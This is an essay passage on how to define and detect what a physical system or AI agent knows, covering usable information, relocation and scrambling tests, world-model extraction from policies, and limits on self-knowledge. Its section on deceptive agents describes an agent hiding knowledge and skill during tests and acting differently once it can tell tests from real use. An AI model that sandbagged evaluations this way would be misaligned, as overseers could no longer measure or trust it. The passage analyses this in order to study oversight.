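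Limiting the effort reverses the order for many of the questions people care about. A chemist who wants to know which reactions would produce a certain molecule can find out from the textbook in minutes, but might need years with the apparatus. However, she could quickly use the apparatus to find the weight of a particular flask, which no textbook records. Flint concluded that a definition would also have to measure how useful or general the questions are, and he asked the commenter how to define both that measure and effort.

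### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already given a precise version of accessible information, the information that a given user can extract with the computation it has. They describe the user by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules, which they call a predictive family. Each rule $f$ reads a record $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every possible answer $y$. It can also make a prediction without any record, written $f[\varnothing](y)$. The penalty for giving the true answer a probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$, which is 0 for certainty and 3 for a probability of one in eight. The uncertainty of this user after reading $X$ is the lowest average penalty that the rules in the family can achieve:

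$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which the record lowers the penalty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The user must be free to ignore the record, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

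Without a record, the best prediction of the object's place in the container gives each place a probability of one in eight, so the first term is 3 bits. A program that can read the register gives the true place a probability of 1, so the second term is 0 and the register contains 3 usable bits. The same program can't detect changes to individual electrons in the case, so its best prediction from the case still gives each place a probability of one in eight, and the case contains 3 − 3 = 0 usable bits for it. If a user with a microscope could tell from the case only which half of the container the object was in, the user's best prediction would give each of four places a probability of one in four. The average penalty would be 2 bits, so the case would contain 3 − 2 = 1 usable bit for that user.

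The table compares three users. A weighing program can add up evidence from single memory cells but can't compare one cell with another. A comparing program can do any calculation on the cells. An ideal laboratory can measure every atom and has unlimited computing power.

| Record | Mutual information with the place | Usable by the weighing program | Usable by the comparing program | Usable by the ideal laboratory |
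|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Imprint on the case | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Encrypted copy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Encrypted copy and key | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The weighing program gets no information about the object's place from the copy and the key, because each cell on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the object is. Finding the place requires comparing the two. Linear predictors in machine learning have a similar limitation because they also rely on weighted sums. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation may contain a lot of information about something but little that a linear predictor can use. Anyone who trains a probe on a network's activations is choosing a similarly limited family of predictors.

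Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme whose encryption key can be public. In their example, the encrypted text has the same mutual information as the original with anything we might want to predict, because unlimited computing could turn either into the other. The random key in our container, by contrast, left the copy with no information for anyone who lacked the key. For a program that only processes ordinary language, the RSA text contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it adds more. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it.

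That gives a better answer for the video recorder. Any single reading of the object's position on the ring is independent of the step, so the 24 readings contain 0 usable bits about the step for a user that can read one stored number but can't subtract one from another. The machine that has worked out the step and stored it has 3 usable bits for the same user, so building the model counts as a gain. But for a user that can subtract, the recorder also has 3 usable bits about the step, so building the model is no longer a gain.

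Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when the data are complicated. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of rules is not too complex, usable information can be estimated from a limited number of examples, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of that number. Someone still has to supply the correct answers for those examples, which is easy for an object in a box but much harder when the goal is to discover whether a machine has learned something that nobody thought to check.

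### Usable by whom

The same record can thus contain 3 bits for one user and none for another. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, call the measure "observer-relative" and apply it to over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They had a language model choose products, then trained another model to predict those choices with and without the listing text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text carried 0.143 bits more usable information about the machine's choices, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information usable by people. The two results are only roughly comparable, because one concerns what people would choose and the other what the machine would choose, but researchers have measured the two kinds of reader separately.

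Flint was reluctant to accept that knowledge depends on a reader. When a commenter suggested that particles represent a fact only within some interpretative frame, Flint asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode. Xu's definition can describe a difference, because the artifact has usable information for a very wide range of readers, including some with modest abilities, while the rock has it only for readers with extraordinary instruments and computing power. For a given reader, the number of usable bits is as objective as whether salt dissolves in a given liquid. But the definition gives no reason to care about one reader more than another.

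For a robot vacuum cleaner, the obvious reader is the controller that directs its movements. If the robot's memory is full of videos that the controller can't use, they contain no usable information about human psychology for that controller. This is close to what Flint wanted to find out. But the formula uses the best rule in the family, which may not be the rule the controller actually runs. If the controller could learn to predict people from the videos, the formula would count their information as usable even before it had learned. Similarly, on the algorithmic account of knowledge, a machine might have a suitable algorithm available and still not know which one to use.

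We could shrink the family to the controller's current rule and the option of ignoring the videos. We would then have to find the controller and separate it from the memory, but under Flint's requirements we can't assume that a region has such parts. Even then, the formula needs a rule that gives probabilities to statements about people, but a vacuum cleaner's controller outputs only motor commands.

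## Knowledge as readiness to act

A video recorder can hold more bits about the world than a machine that has worked out how the world behaves, but the recorder does nothing with them. Flint judged his earlier definitions by whether they identified the information behind effective, goal-directed action. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he tries to turn that standard into a definition.

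### Committing to one version of the world

Flint's first example is a computer that scans the sky for a satellite. It picks up noisy radio signals and gradually combines them into an estimate of the satellite's position. It has only enough power to send one message, so it must settle on a position before it transmits.

In an example with invented numbers, the satellite is in one of eight positions. Before the scan, the computer would eventually reach the satellite in 90% of runs, wherever the satellite is, because there is still time to look. Just before transmission, with its aim fixed on position 5, the computer would succeed in 99% of runs if the satellite is there and in none if it is anywhere else. Averaged over all eight positions, its success rate has dropped from 90% to about 12%. But the satellite is at position 5, so the computer's actual chance of success has risen from 90% to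 99%.

This is odd, because we usually think knowledge makes an agent more adaptable. Flint considers someone who grows up in a community that bans technology and then learns to use a search engine. She can now find food, housing and health care in many more situations. But she would do worse than before in a world where search engines exist and give wrong answers, and there are far more ways for a search engine to be wrong than to be right. Her success now depends on search engines giving right answers. Flint suggests we might measure knowledge by how sensitive a system's expected performance is to the configuration of its surroundings.

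### The relocation test

Flint imagines a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its steering accordingly. Just as the kart enters a right turn, we freeze the world and replace the turn with a left one. The computer needs a few observations to detect the change, and by then it has partly committed to going right, so the kart takes the left turn worse than it would have after an ordinary approach.

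Flint calls this "kidnapping" the agent. We move an agent suddenly into a different environment and compare its performance there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start. Write $V(e)$ for its success rate in environment $e$ when it starts there, and $V(e' \to e)$ for its success rate in $e$ after a sudden move from $e'$. The shortfall is

$$D = V(e) - V(e' \to e)$$

and we average it over many similar environments. The larger the average shortfall, the more the agent had learned about the places it came from.

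Flint compares this kart with two others. The first drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. The second drives the same way but also records all its sensor data on a hard drive. The success rates below are invented. Success means getting round the left turn within a set time.

| Kart | Left turn after an ordinary approach | Left turn swapped in at the last moment | Shortfall |
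|---|---|---|---|
| Models the turn | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Bumps into walls | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Bumps into walls and records data | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The recording kart has more mutual information with the track than the modelling kart does. But its steering doesn't depend on the hard drive, so it scores zero, which is the result Flint wanted.

But the score depends on more than what the kart has learned about the turn. If we gave the modelling kart a faster camera, it would notice the swap sooner, and its success rate after the move might rise from 40% to 80%. Its score would then fall from 55 points to 15, even though it would know just as much about the right turn as before. Flint correctly points out that the trick would work even on a kart built for tracks that change shape, as long as its model took time to build, but the size of the shortfall would still partly reflect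 how quickly the kart relearns.

The test also misses knowledge that is equally useful in both places. The kart may have an excellent model of how tyres grip tarmac, but that model is just as useful at the left turn, so moving the kart there doesn't reveal it. We would have to move the kart onto ice to detect it. Mutual information likewise fails to detect knowledge of facts that never vary. To find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner had learned what all people have in common, we would need a household of people who lacked those common features.

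Some things also adapt to their surroundings without learning anything in the ordinary sense. A shoe that has moulded to one foot fits a second foot worse than it would have if the second foot had worn it from new. By this test, the shoe has accumulated knowledge of the first foot. Perhaps we could accept that, but somebody still has to decide what is an agent and what counts as performing well, and Flint had ruled out "agent" as a basic concept.

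### The map that nobody used

Flint gives up the definition for a different reason. He returns to the sailing ship whose crew is mapping a coastline, and supposes that the ship sinks before anyone uses or shares the map. Nobody's actions depended on the map, so the ship would have performed the same on any task whatever the map showed. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and it seems strange to deny that this was knowledge.

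We could save the test by counting the drawing of the map as the task. If a crew were moved to another coast halfway through, its map might match neither coast, which would be a shortfall. But the result would then depend on which tasks we chose to score, and almost anything could pass if we had enough freedom to choose.

Several readers thought that the answer lay in who could use the map. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, one of them proposed that a map holds knowledge about a coast for a helmsman to the extent that he can adjust his steering to the coast by looking at the map and not at the coast itself. They gave four conditions for saying that he is actually using this knowledge:

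- changing the map changes how he steers
- without the map, he would reach his destination in fewer of the ways the world might be
- once he has the map, seeing the coast as well adds little
- without the map, seeing the coast would add a lot

Suppose, with invented figures, that he reaches a village on time in 20 out of 100 combinations of wind and coastline without the map or a view of the coast. The map alone raises this to 85, the view alone to 88, and both together to 90. The view adds 68 successes without the map but only 5 with it, so the map already gives him nearly all the benefit of looking.

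The sunken map was never used, so the commenter also had to define what makes a helmsman *able* to use a map. They suggested that a small change, such as bringing the map aboard, should be enough to make him use it. But they noted that a helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this map, so we would have to change his goals as well as his location. They had no rule for how much change to allow and left the definition unfinished.

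Another commenter, johnswentworth, described information as a limit on the plans open to an agent. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he imagined a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. The smith's plan assigns an action to every state of the world, but it must assign the same action to any two states he can't tell apart. If there are two kinds of iron and two treatments, a smith who can't distinguish the iron has only two plans. A piece of paper whose symbols vary with the composition gives him four, and the extra plans are open to him even if he never treats any iron. Similarly, we could say the map opened up new routes for the ship even though nobody took them.

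In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner suggested that the sunken map seems like knowledge because our picture of the world includes people who can read maps, so we class maps as knowledge before we have seen anyone use them. He thought someone could try to predict this from the map's atoms alone, but would get strange results in unusual cases unless they also modelled who was around to read it. This explains the intuition quite well, but it means the intuition is partly about the map's surroundings.

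The best objection to Flint's verdict on the ship came from a reader who applied his argument to the recording go-kart. We could retrieve the hard drive and see that its recordings were accurate, so denying that the drive held knowledge would be equally strange. Either both the map and the drive contain knowledge or neither does. The reader did see a difference of degree, because getting the shape of the track from sensor data takes more computation than getting the shape of a coast from a map. But that difference concerns how hard the information is to use, whereas the test excluded the drive because nobody used it.

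This objection seems right. If we count the map because someone could read it, we must also count the recorder, though for less because it takes effort to read, and that brings us close to usable information again. Requiring actual use is too strict for the vacuum cleaner, because its owner would like to find any model of human psychology before the machine acts on it. But allowing any possible reader with a laboratory is too lenient, since the reader that matters is the machine's own controller.

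### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test much like Flint's, except that the task is always survival. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its surroundings "syntactic information", and the part of it that the system needs to keep existing "semantic information".

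They chose survival because they wanted a goal that nobody has to assign from outside. They also wanted to avoid depending on a system's history, which evolutionary theories of meaning rely on. On those theories, a small black spot in a frog's visual field means a fly because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat. Those theories don't apply to a system that natural selection did not shape, such as a robot.

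The test starts from a probability distribution $p(x_0, y_0)$ over the initial states of the system and its environment. We scramble the correlation between them by replacing this with $p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$. Each state of the system is as common as before, and so is each state of the environment, but the pairing is now random. We then let both versions run for a time $\tau$ under the same laws and compare them with a viability function $V$, which measures how far the system still exists. The value of the information is

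$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat{p}_{X_\tau})$$

where the hat marks the scrambled version. For $V$, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high, the bacterium is unlikely to be alive.

They give three examples. If we swap rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, an hour later they are in much the same condition as if we had left them alone. But birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is are more likely to die within a year if we move them to random forests. The information has high value for the birds and very little for the rocks or the hurricanes.

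Partial scrambling shows which bits affect viability. We merge some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart, and look for the merger that removes the most information without changing viability. The information left is the semantic information. If a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the bit specifying which of two places has food affects its survival, it has 1 bit of semantic information.

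In a less extreme case, Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulate an agent in the middle of a row of five places. It knows exactly where the food is, which takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, and it can eat whenever the food is within one place of it. Because it can eat immediately if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, it only needs to distinguish place 1, the middle group and place 5, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The agent's semantic information is the entropy of that three-way distinction, about 1.37 bits.

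The value of information can also be negative. A bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if we scrambled its information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert see this as an advantage, because something that represents the world should be able to misrepresent it.

The table applies both tests to Flint's cases.

| Case | Relocation test | Scrambling test |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in orbit | No shortfall | Little or no semantic information |
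| Kart that models turns | Shortfall | Semantic information only if a bad turn can destroy the kart |
| Kart that records data | No shortfall | None, unless the recordings affect its survival |
| Computer that stores an object's location | Shortfall only if it uses the location | None, unless the location affects its survival |
| Map on the sunken ship | No shortfall | Some, if such maps help other ships in the distribution survive |
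| Computer that studies its own circuits | No new environment to move it to | The test covers only information about the surroundings |

Scrambling deals well with the rock and the recorder, and perhaps better with the ship than Flint's test does. The distribution covers many possible voyages, so a map could count as semantic information because ships with maps generally avoid the rocks, even if one ship sinks in a storm before its crew uses its map. But the scrambling test is too narrow for the computer that finds an object and stores its location. Flint wanted to say that this computer gains knowledge, but the computer would survive just as well without the stored location. As for self-knowledge, Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention that scrambling the correlations between a system's own parts might reveal "internal" semantic information, but they leave this for future work.

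Kolchinsky and Wolpert also admit that the scientist still chooses the viability function. They defend this choice by arguing that the function applies to any physical system, and that an agent must keep existing to achieve almost any other goal. The scientist also chooses the system's boundary, the length of time and the starting distribution. For these, they suggest searching for the choices that give the most semantic information, and treating a system as an agent to the extent that it has a lot. If this worked, it would give Flint a way to define "agent" in terms of physics. But a vacuum cleaner could understand its owners very well and still last no longer than any other, and the test would miss what it knew.

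### Beliefs inferred from choices

Decision theorists infer beliefs from behaviour without looking inside the agent. If a person would rather have ten pounds if it rains tomorrow than ten pounds if a fair coin lands heads, she presumably thinks rain is more than 50% likely. Leonard Savage proved more generally that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, the agent acts as if it had a particular set of probabilities and was maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by those probabilities. On a behavioural definition, the probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

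Saying that an agent acts "as if" it has beliefs and a utility function is a weak claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we may be able to say the same of a policy that picks its actions at random, which needs no knowledge of anything. They also prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned accurate probabilities for what its actions do, and that an observer can work out those probabilities from its choices.

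The term "world model" is a loose one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues mean something specific, an approximation to the probability $p$ that a given action in one state leads to a given next state, for every such combination. They make these assumptions:

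- The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent has at least two actions, can see the whole state, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- Goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state next and another eventually, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
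- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

For any $n$ greater than 1, the policy then determines an estimate of each $p$, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.5, a perfect agent with a maximum depth of 101 gives an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.1. For a perfect agent with a depth of 10,001, the bound falls to 0.007. So even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if it can meet the same standard on very long tasks.

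### How an observer extracts the probabilities

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to learn this figure from the robot's behavior. We ask the robot to push the door ten times and offer it two ways to succeed. It can raise its left arm first and then get at most $r$ openings, or raise its right arm first and then get more than $r$. A robot that maximizes its chance of success will raise the arm paired with the more likely result.

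| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Arm the robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches arms at $r = 3$, so the observer estimates that the door opens about 3 times in 10. A less reliable robot might switch at the wrong point. If its success rate only has to be 60% of the best possible, it could raise its left arm at $r = 2$, because 38% is more than 60% of 62%. It couldn't do so at $r = 1$, where 15% is far too low. With more pushes, the observer would get a finer estimate.

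The observer needs only the agent's policy, not its activations or training details. The proof also uses only a small set of such goals. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

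The theorem comes close to confirming Flint's working hypothesis that nothing gains power over its environment without knowledge of it, but only for agents with many goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect at this and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Even an agent covered by the theorem may know little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent of depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The theorem does not apply to the kart that bumps into walls, which has only one goal.

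*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, because at one half it could toss a coin between the two arms every time and reveal nothing. The agent also need not see the whole state, and the result holds even if every state looks the same to it. In Cifuentes's proof, such an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random after its first action, because it has unlimited time. It needs to know the probabilities only to decide which of the two goals is more likely to come about.

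This is a strange sort of knowledge, and Cifuentes acknowledges that the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. This is possible because the observer states the goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere can do as well as possible without knowing anything about the underlying world.

Richens and colleagues show that the policy contains the information, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan, or that it "knows" the probabilities in any deeper sense. The theorem would still apply if the robot had an enormous table listing which arm to raise for every goal.

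A variation on the theorem does give a behavioural definition of belief. We assume that the agent has its own model $\mathcal{M}$ of the world and that its choices are nearly the best ones according to $\mathcal{M}$, whether or not they are good in reality. The same procedure then recovers $\mathcal{M}$. If the robot wrongly believed that the door opened 70% of the time, it would switch arms at $r = 7$, and we could infer its belief from that. This assumes less than Savage's theorem does, because the agent need not rank all its options and its choices can be somewhat inconsistent with its model. But we can't use the procedure to find out whether the agent has a model, since we have assumed that it does.

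### When the agent may be deceptive

Suppose the robot knows that the door opens 30% of the time but wants us to think the figure is 70%. It too can switch arms at $r = 7$. It then makes exactly the same choices as an honest robot with a false belief, so no procedure based only on these choices can tell the two apart.

But choices depend on goals as well as beliefs. Richens and colleagues describe their result as one of three related inferences. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the world model. Their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal. The observer therefore has to know the agent's goal, and will be wrong about it if the agent is deceptive.

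We could catch the robot by making it carry out the task. At $r = 5$ it would raise its right arm, which commits it to getting more than five openings. It would then succeed less than 5% of the time, whereas the other choice would have succeeded about 95% of the time. But to see that this was a poor result, we would have to know how well it could have done, which requires knowing about the door. If we can test the door ourselves, we don't need the robot to tell us about it. The robot could mislead us most easily about things we can't check, which are the things we would most like to ask it about.

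A deceptive agent can defeat the relocation test in a similar way. A go-kart that recognised the test could drive into walls on purpose, score 70% with and without the swap, and appear to have learned nothing. Faking knowledge is much harder than hiding it, because a kart that takes a blind corner perfectly every time must be getting information about the corner from somewhere. Good performance is therefore fairly strong evidence that an agent knows something, while poor performance is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Richens and colleagues note that, even without deception, an agent that has learned a good model but plans badly may fail their competence condition, in which case their method underestimates what the agent knows.

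A policy covers every situation, including those in which the agent would stop pretending, so a kart that hides its skill only during tests still has a policy under which it uses that skill later. This doesn't help an observer much, because the observer can sample the policy only in situations the observer can set up, and an agent that can tell these from real ones can behave differently in each. Richens and colleagues hope their theorem will help make capable agents safer, since the longer the tasks an agent can manage, the more accurate the world model an observer can extract from it. The extraction works if the agent sincerely pursues the goals it is given during it. If the agent doesn't, its world model must still be present in the activations that produce its behaviour, and the researchers suggest that probes might recover knowledge their method misses.

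## Limits on an agent's knowledge of itself

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, says that an agent knows a fact if it is free to act differently depending on that fact. For example, a smith who can tell two kinds of iron apart has more plans open to him than one who can't. Garrabrant proves that, under this definition, an embedded agent can't know its own action. Physicists and logicians have proved other limits on self-knowledge, but even together these results fall far short of ruling out asking a machine about itself.

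### Knowledge as freedom to choose

Let $E$ be the set of environments the agent might be in and $A$ the set of actions it can take. A policy is a function from $E$ to $A$, and $P$ is the set of policies the agent could implement. A fact is a function $\phi$ that gives the answer to some question, such as whether the sky is blue, in each environment. Knowing a fact means knowing the answer to its question.

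To build a conditional policy, we pick a policy from $P$ for each possible answer. Write $c(f)$ for the policy we pick for the answer $f$. In each environment, the conditional policy does whatever the policy for the true answer would do there:

$$p_c(e) = c(\phi(e))(e)$$

The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy we can build this way is also in $P$.

Suppose an agent must push a red button or a green one. If only the colour of the sky matters, there are four policies.

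| Policy | If the sky is blue | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red |
| Always green | Green | Green |
| Match | Red | Green |
| Reverse | Green | Red |

An agent that has only the policies "always red" and "always green" doesn't know whether the sky is blue. If we pick "always red" when the sky is blue and "always green" when it isn't, we get "match", which the agent doesn't have. An agent with all four policies does know, because combining any of them in this way gives one of the four.

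An agent with every policy except "reverse" doesn't know either, even though it can match the button to the sky perfectly. Garrabrant points out that an agent could therefore lose knowledge just by committing never to follow certain policies. This is odd, because a commitment about which buttons to press shouldn't make the agent worse at seeing the sky.

In simpler cases the definition agrees with epistemic logic. Suppose we connect the four-position sensor to a machine that can follow any policy based on the reading. The machine can act on which half the object is in but not on whether its position is odd, so it knows only the first.

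### Why an agent can't know its own action

An embedded agent is part of its environment, so each environment includes what the agent does in it, and the agent's action is a fact like any other. Suppose the agent has at least two actions, $a$ and $b$, and that "always $a$" and "always $b$" are both available to it.

1. Assume the agent knows its own action.
2. For the answer "$a$", pick the policy "always $b$". For every other answer, pick "always $a$".
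3. By the definition, the resulting conditional policy must be available. It does $b$ wherever the agent does $a$, and $a$ wherever the agent does anything else.
4. Now look for an environment where the agent follows this policy. If the agent does $a$ there, the policy requires $b$. If the agent does something else there, the policy requires $a$. So the agent never follows it.
5. An agent can't implement a policy that it could never consistently follow, so the policy isn't available. This contradicts step 3, and the agent doesn't know its own action.

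The proof assumes only that there are two actions, that the agent can take either one regardless of its environment, and that self-contradictory policies are unavailable to it. But these premises all depend on which policies the agent "could" implement, and Garrabrant says he doesn't know what "could" means here.

Defining which policies an agent could implement is hard. Each environment already includes what the agent does. If an agent could implement only a policy it follows in every environment, exactly one policy would qualify, so "always $a$" and "always $b$" couldn't both be available.

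If we instead counted a policy as available when the agent follows it in at least one environment, the agent would know nothing. Suppose one policy differs from what the agent actually does exactly when the sky is blue, and another differs exactly when it isn't. Both are available, because the agent follows each of them in some environment. But using the first when the sky is blue and the second when it isn't gives a policy that the agent follows in no environment, so the agent doesn't count as knowing whether the sky is blue. The same argument works for any question with two or more possible answers.

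So "could" must have a meaning in between, presumably about what would happen if the agent chose differently. That is a problem in decision theory, and Garrabrant suspects that nobody will understand an embedded agent's knowledge without solving it.

### The agent with no choices

An agent with only one available policy, such as a rock, counts as knowing everything under this definition. Every conditional policy we build from that one policy is the same policy, so the definition's condition holds for every fact, including the agent's own action.

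One commenter proposed asking whether the agent could demonstrate its knowledge. For any two different answers to the question, there would have to be two environments, one where each answer is correct, and an available policy that acts differently in them. The rock fails this test because it does the same thing in every environment.

A thermostat with a single fixed policy still passes, though. Suppose it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm. We can compare a cold room on a day when tea is expensive with a warm room on a day when tea is cheap. The thermostat acts differently in the two cases, so it counts as knowing whether tea is expensive. We could exclude it by requiring at least two constant policies, such as "always on" and "always off". But that requirement is the premise of Garrabrant's proof, so no embedded agent would then know its own action.

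### Knowing part of a fact

Garrabrant also lists ways an agent can make some use of a fact without knowing it. Suppose an object is at one of positions 1 to 4, and a machine acts twice, choosing $a$ or $b$ and then $c$ or $d$. With no information, the machine has four policies, one for each pair of actions. The table shows how many policies it has in other cases.

| What the machine can find out | Available policies | Does it know whether the position is odd? |
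|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | No |
| Whether the position is odd | 16 | Yes |
| Whether it is odd or whether it is above 2, but not both | 28 | No |
| The exact position, but only if it starts with $a$ | 18 | No |
| The exact position, after its first action | 32 | No |
| The exact position, before it acts | 256 | Yes |

The machine with 28 policies has time to work out either whether the position is odd or whether it is above 2 before it acts, but not both. It can do everything the machine with 16 policies can do and more, yet by the definition it doesn't know whether the position is odd. To know that, it would have to be able to use any one of its policies for odd positions and any other for even ones, including policies that depend on whether the position is above 2. This verdict seems wrong, which suggests that the number of policies matters as well as whether they can be combined.

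The list also includes a signal that sometimes gives the position and otherwise gives nothing, a signal that is wrong in a few environments, and an agent limited to policies that a computer could carry out. An agent might also have every policy except one. Garrabrant finds this hard to imagine as a state of knowledge but thinks something like it may be necessary for self-reference.

The most useful case for self-knowledge is the machine that learns something between its two actions. Its first action, $a$ or $b$, is settled before it chooses between $c$ and $d$, so it can follow $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, or the other way round, without contradiction. An agent can therefore know what it has just done, even if it can't know what it is doing now.

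### Observers inside the system they observe

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This limit doesn't depend on choice. It holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or at random.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, an observer inside a system can't distinguish all of the system's states because it has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system. For example, if a system has three memory cells, each holding 0 or 1, and the observer consists of the first two, then the system has eight possible states but the observer has only four. The observer is in the same state whether the third cell holds 0 or 1, so it can't tell those two states of the system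 apart.

This argument applies only if the third cell can vary while the other two stay the same. If the first cell always held a copy of the third, the system would have only four possible states, and the observer could distinguish them all. So the observer can keep track of the third cell by dedicating one of its own cells to it, but it can't keep track of everything when all eight combinations are possible. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy has the same difficulty.

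Breuer's result concerns the whole system, but Aerts proves a similar one about the observer alone in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*. He requires the result of an observation to be a property of the observer's own state when the measurement ends, and uses a diagonal argument to show that the observer cannot perfectly observe some of its own properties. Diagonal arguments work by constructing a case that conflicts with every available answer, as Garrabrant did with the policy that swaps $a$ and $b$.

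Without Aerts's requirement, self-knowledge comes too cheaply, as it did for Flint's rock.

### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a related problem in sentences about knowledge, called the Knower paradox. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes it as a purified form of the surprise examination, an older puzzle in which a teacher announces an exam on a day that the pupils won't be able to know in advance.

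The paradox needs a language that can describe its own sentences. According to *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* (2014), Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of adding and multiplying whole numbers, is enough for this. We give every sentence a number and introduce a predicate $K$ that is true of the numbers of known sentences. A standard technique from Kurt Gödel's work then produces a sentence $D$ for which we can prove

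$$D \leftrightarrow K(\text{not-}D)$$

In effect, $D$ means "it is known that this sentence is false". We also make three assumptions about knowledge:

- Whatever is known is true.
- It is known that if not-$D$ is known, then not-$D$ is true.
- If something is known, then whatever we can prove from it is known too.

The contradiction takes five steps.

1. Suppose $D$ is true. Then not-$D$ is known, because that is what $D$ amounts to.
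2. Whatever is known is true, so not-$D$ is true. This contradicts our supposition, so $D$ must be false.
3. We have just proved not-$D$. Apart from arithmetic, the proof used only one premise, that if not-$D$ is known then it is true.
4. That premise is itself known, so anything we can prove from it is known. Therefore not-$D$ is known.
5. But if not-$D$ is known, then $D$ is true, and step 2 showed that $D$ is false.

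All three assumptions hold for the sensor in epistemic logic, but they lead to no contradiction because knowledge there applies to sets of states, not to sentences. The paradox would require a set $D$ containing exactly the states in which the sensor knows not-$D$, and no such set exists. Since the sensor knows only truths, every state in $D$ would also lie outside $D$, so $D$ would have to be empty. But then not-$D$ would be true in every state, the sensor would always know it, and $D$ would have to contain every state.

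The usual response to the paradox of the knower is to treat knowledge as an operator, which turns one sentence into another, rather than as a predicate that applies to the names of sentences. Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that switching to operators is not enough by itself to escape the paradox.

This escape is little help with a language model, because we ask it about sentences. Suppose a machine takes sentences as input and answers "Yes", "No" or "?", and that it answers "Yes" only to truths. Let $D$ be the sentence "this machine answers 'Yes' to not-$D$". If the machine did answer "Yes" to not-$D$, then $D$ would be true, and the machine would have answered "Yes" to a falsehood. So it must answer "No" or "?" to not-$D$. That makes $D$ false, so we have proved not-$D$, a truth to which the machine can't answer "Yes".

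The machine can't affirm this truth, but that alone isn't a contradiction. We get a contradiction only if we also assume that the machine knows it is reliable and that it affirms everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers disagree about how far the second assumption is responsible for the paradox, but no real machine draws every conclusion available to it, so the paradox doesn't show that a real machine's knowledge is incoherent.

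### Devices that answer questions about their own universe

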